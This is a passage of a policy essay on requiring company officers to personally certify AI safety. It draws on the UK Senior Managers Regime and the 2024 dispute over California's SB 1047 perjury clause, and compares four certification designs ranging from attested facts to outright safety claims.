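An independent survey of bank employees found a smaller improvement. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Nobody compared these banks with similar ones outside the regime, so other reforms after the financial crisis could explain some or all of the rise.

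The disciplinary record is less encouraging. In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of 16 cases in which they had disciplined senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. That is roughly one case for every 490 of the 7,850 or so senior management roles. The PRA called the number of reports modest. It also found no clear sign that the regime had led firms to cut managers' pay more often after something went wrong.

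Even so, I would not dismiss the regime.

Some firms said the UK's Senior Managers Regime had led to better handovers between managers and clearer duties for the board, and about 70% of supervisors at the Prudential Regulation Authority said it helped them hold individuals to account. When supervisors write to a bank about a risk, they increasingly ask which manager is responsible for fixing it. An AI regulator could ask companies the same question without requiring any certification.

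### Whether the officer can know: the 2024 dispute

The argument over SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, was largely about whether officers could know what they would have to swear to under its early versions. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, said the certification that developers would have to make before training a model required certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Chris Lengerich, a start-up founder quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, also said it was impossible to say in advance whether a model would have hazardous capabilities. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models.

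The State Senate nevertheless passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024), and the dispute intensified over the summer. The start-up incubator Y Combinator wrote a letter that about 140 start-ups signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes the letter's claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

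The bill's author, Wiener, replied on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), calling the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, so good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions and harm caused by a model are not perjury. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) answered in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Less than two weeks later, legislators removed the perjury clause.

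Brookings agreed with Wiener on perjury. It also rejected the claim that developers had to prove their models safe, because the bill by then required only "reasonable assurance".

Wiener and Brookings were right to reject Y Combinator's claim that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse, since that failure is not a lie. But under section 125 of California's Penal Code, an officer who signed a certification without forming any view on whether it was true could still have been at risk of a perjury charge.

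The bill's opponents misdescribed perjury, but they had a point about what officers would be swearing to. The Chamber's objection was better, and Brookings did not fully answer it. The April certification was about a model that did not yet exist, although developers could accept the bill's safety duties instead. Under the July version, an officer would in effect have sworn to sentence (C), "the model poses no unreasonable catastrophic risk".

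Wiener's letter was not fully accurate either. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but Brookings describes a later amendment that stopped the state from suing over careless practices before any harm was imminent.

Brookings thought that removing the perjury clause might make little difference, because prosecutors rarely use such clauses. The state seems to have expected few cases too. From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, an opponent's post, quotes a Senate committee's estimate that jailing people under the new perjury provisions would cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars", probably enough for only a few prisoners. But even a prosecution that ends in acquittal, like that of the Boeing pilot Mark Forkner, is hard on the accused, and Brookings mentions the worry that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a developer.

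### Side effects

Having to sign a report personally gives an officer a reason to cut anything that might later look wrong. OpenAI published Apollo's finding about GPT-5.3-Codex even though it cast doubt on some of the test results. If an officer had to swear to the whole report, her lawyer might advise her to cut passages like that one. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking fixed questions, such as "Which tests did you not run on the released version?", and treating a missing answer as a violation. They have little control over what companies leave out of blog posts and interviews, so it would help to limit the certification to the official filing.

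Officers would also have a reason to weaken the framework. If the CTO must certify that "we complied with our framework", she will prefer a framework that says "we conduct appropriate testing" to one that says "we run all twelve tests on the final model". The company already has this incentive, but certification would extend it to officers personally. Legislators could counter it by setting minimum contents for frameworks or by having an outside verifier judge whether a framework is adequate.

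If officers must certify safety personally, the blame for a false statement may still fall on junior staff. PYMNTS's *California's New CCPA Rules Bring Corporate Accountability to the Individual Level* (2025) predicts that companies will respond to the state's privacy rules with sub-certifications from staff, like those used in financial reporting, which can give the executive someone to blame. A law can counter this by naming a senior signer and making her responsible for checking what her staff send her.

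It is less clear whether the officer who signs should also run the testing department. According to PYMNTS, an executive who files an internal cybersecurity audit in California must be independent of the cybersecurity team. A similar rule for AI would stop the CTO from certifying her own department's tests, but whoever signed instead would know less about them. New York's cybersecurity rule avoids this choice by requiring both the top executive and the security chief to sign.

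Finally, good candidates might refuse the job. Most firms in the PRA's survey said the UK regime had not stopped them from hiring people with the skills they needed. The main difficulty was in information technology and digital services, where candidates knew less about the regime and were also in demand elsewhere. AI companies hire from the same group. However, the PRA had no figures on whether outsiders were staying away, and its regime requires only reasonable steps. A threat of prison would probably put off more people, especially if they had to certify something they could not know.

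Some companies might spend money on lawyers instead of tests. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted that developers would hire lawyers and consultants or hold back their most advanced products. It suggested that relying on expert advice could help show that a developer had not meant to lie. That is sensible legal advice, but obtaining an expert's opinion does not make a model safer.

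### Four possible designs

How serious these problems are depends on what the officer certifies. The table shows what she would sign about each sample sentence under four designs.

| Design | (A) The tests ran | (B) We complied | (C) No unreasonable risk | (D) Safeguards will prevent misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts only | Date, model version and result of each test | Which listed requirements the company met | Nothing | Results of attempts to defeat the safeguards |
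| Process | She checked the test records | The company tracks compliance, and these failures are known | Qualified staff assessed the risk, and she read any dissent | Staff monitor misuse and report it to her |
| Reasoned judgement | The facts, as evidence | Her view, with any doubtful readings explained | Her view, with reasons and uncertainty | A forecast, with known weaknesses |
| Outright safety | The sentence as it stands | The sentence as it stands | The sentence as it stands | The sentence as it stands |

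#### Certifying facts

This design is the easiest to enforce. A form with a column for the model version would have shown that the twelfth test was outdated, unless someone entered a false version number, which an investigator could check against the logs. The officer can find out every answer before she signs. California's privacy rules already work roughly like this.

The weakness of certifying only facts about testing is that a company could run twelve easy tests on the right version of a system and certify them all honestly. If the company had to publish those facts, they would still help outside experts see that the tests were easy.

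#### Certifying the process

Here the officer vouches for the process that produces the facts, much as executives do under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley. This suits large companies, where no officer can run the tests herself. It also addresses the CTO's mistake most directly, because she has to certify that she checked.

The law would need to specify how much checking is enough. Suppose an officer must certify a checklist of twelve safety tests, one of which was run on an outdated version of the model. If she traces three tests, chosen at random, back to the logs, she has a 25% chance of picking the outdated one. If she traces six, the chance is 50%. Comparing all twelve version numbers with the released model might take an hour, so a rule could require that comparison for every test and a deeper check for a few.

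A process certification can become a form that everyone signs routinely. Asking the officer to list the failures she found would make that harder, and a list that is empty every quarter should make a regulator suspicious. But, as with New York's cybersecurity filings, the penalty for admitting a failure must be much smaller than the penalty for hiding one.

#### Certifying a judgement with its uncertainty

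The public cares most about (C), and the first two designs leave it out. An officer could instead sign a statement such as "We think it unlikely that the model would give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. One test ran on an older version, and one of our seven evaluators disagrees." She can know whether she believes this and whether she has left out an important reason to doubt it. Courts could apply the reasoning in *Omnicare*, under which an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong.

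The difficulty with personal certification is that it is hard to tell an officer's good judgements from bad ones. Suppose one officer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. Even if the second is right, nine years out of ten will pass without a catastrophe on average, so one such year is poor evidence for either estimate. Smaller predictions are more useful. For example, a developer's forecast of how long outside experts will need to break its safeguards can be proved wrong within weeks.

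Officers may also hedge so heavily that their statements are meaningless. A regulator could ask an officer for a numerical range and for the result that would change her mind, but it cannot design a form that forces her to commit to a definite view. Criminal penalties should probably apply only if she lies about her view or hides evidence against it.

#### Certifying safety outright

An unqualified certification of (C) or (D) would reassure the public most but has the least support. No accepted standard defines an acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk, and experts have repeatedly broken developers' safeguards. An officer who had read the test results for GPT-5.3-Codex could not honestly have signed (D).

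If the law punished only knowingly false certifications, an officer who had not read the safety evidence could escape liability for signing a false one. Companies would then have a reason to keep the signing officer uninformed. The doctrine of wilful blindness would cover only officers who deliberately avoided the truth. If the law instead punished every false certification, even a careful officer would risk punishment for what strangers do with the model.

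Some supporters might accept this and argue that a company should not release a model if no informed officer will vouch for its safety. That would amount to a ban on such releases, and the decision would rest with whichever officer was most willing to sign. A legislature that wants such a ban could instead have a regulator decide whether each model is safe enough, as the FAA does for aircraft.
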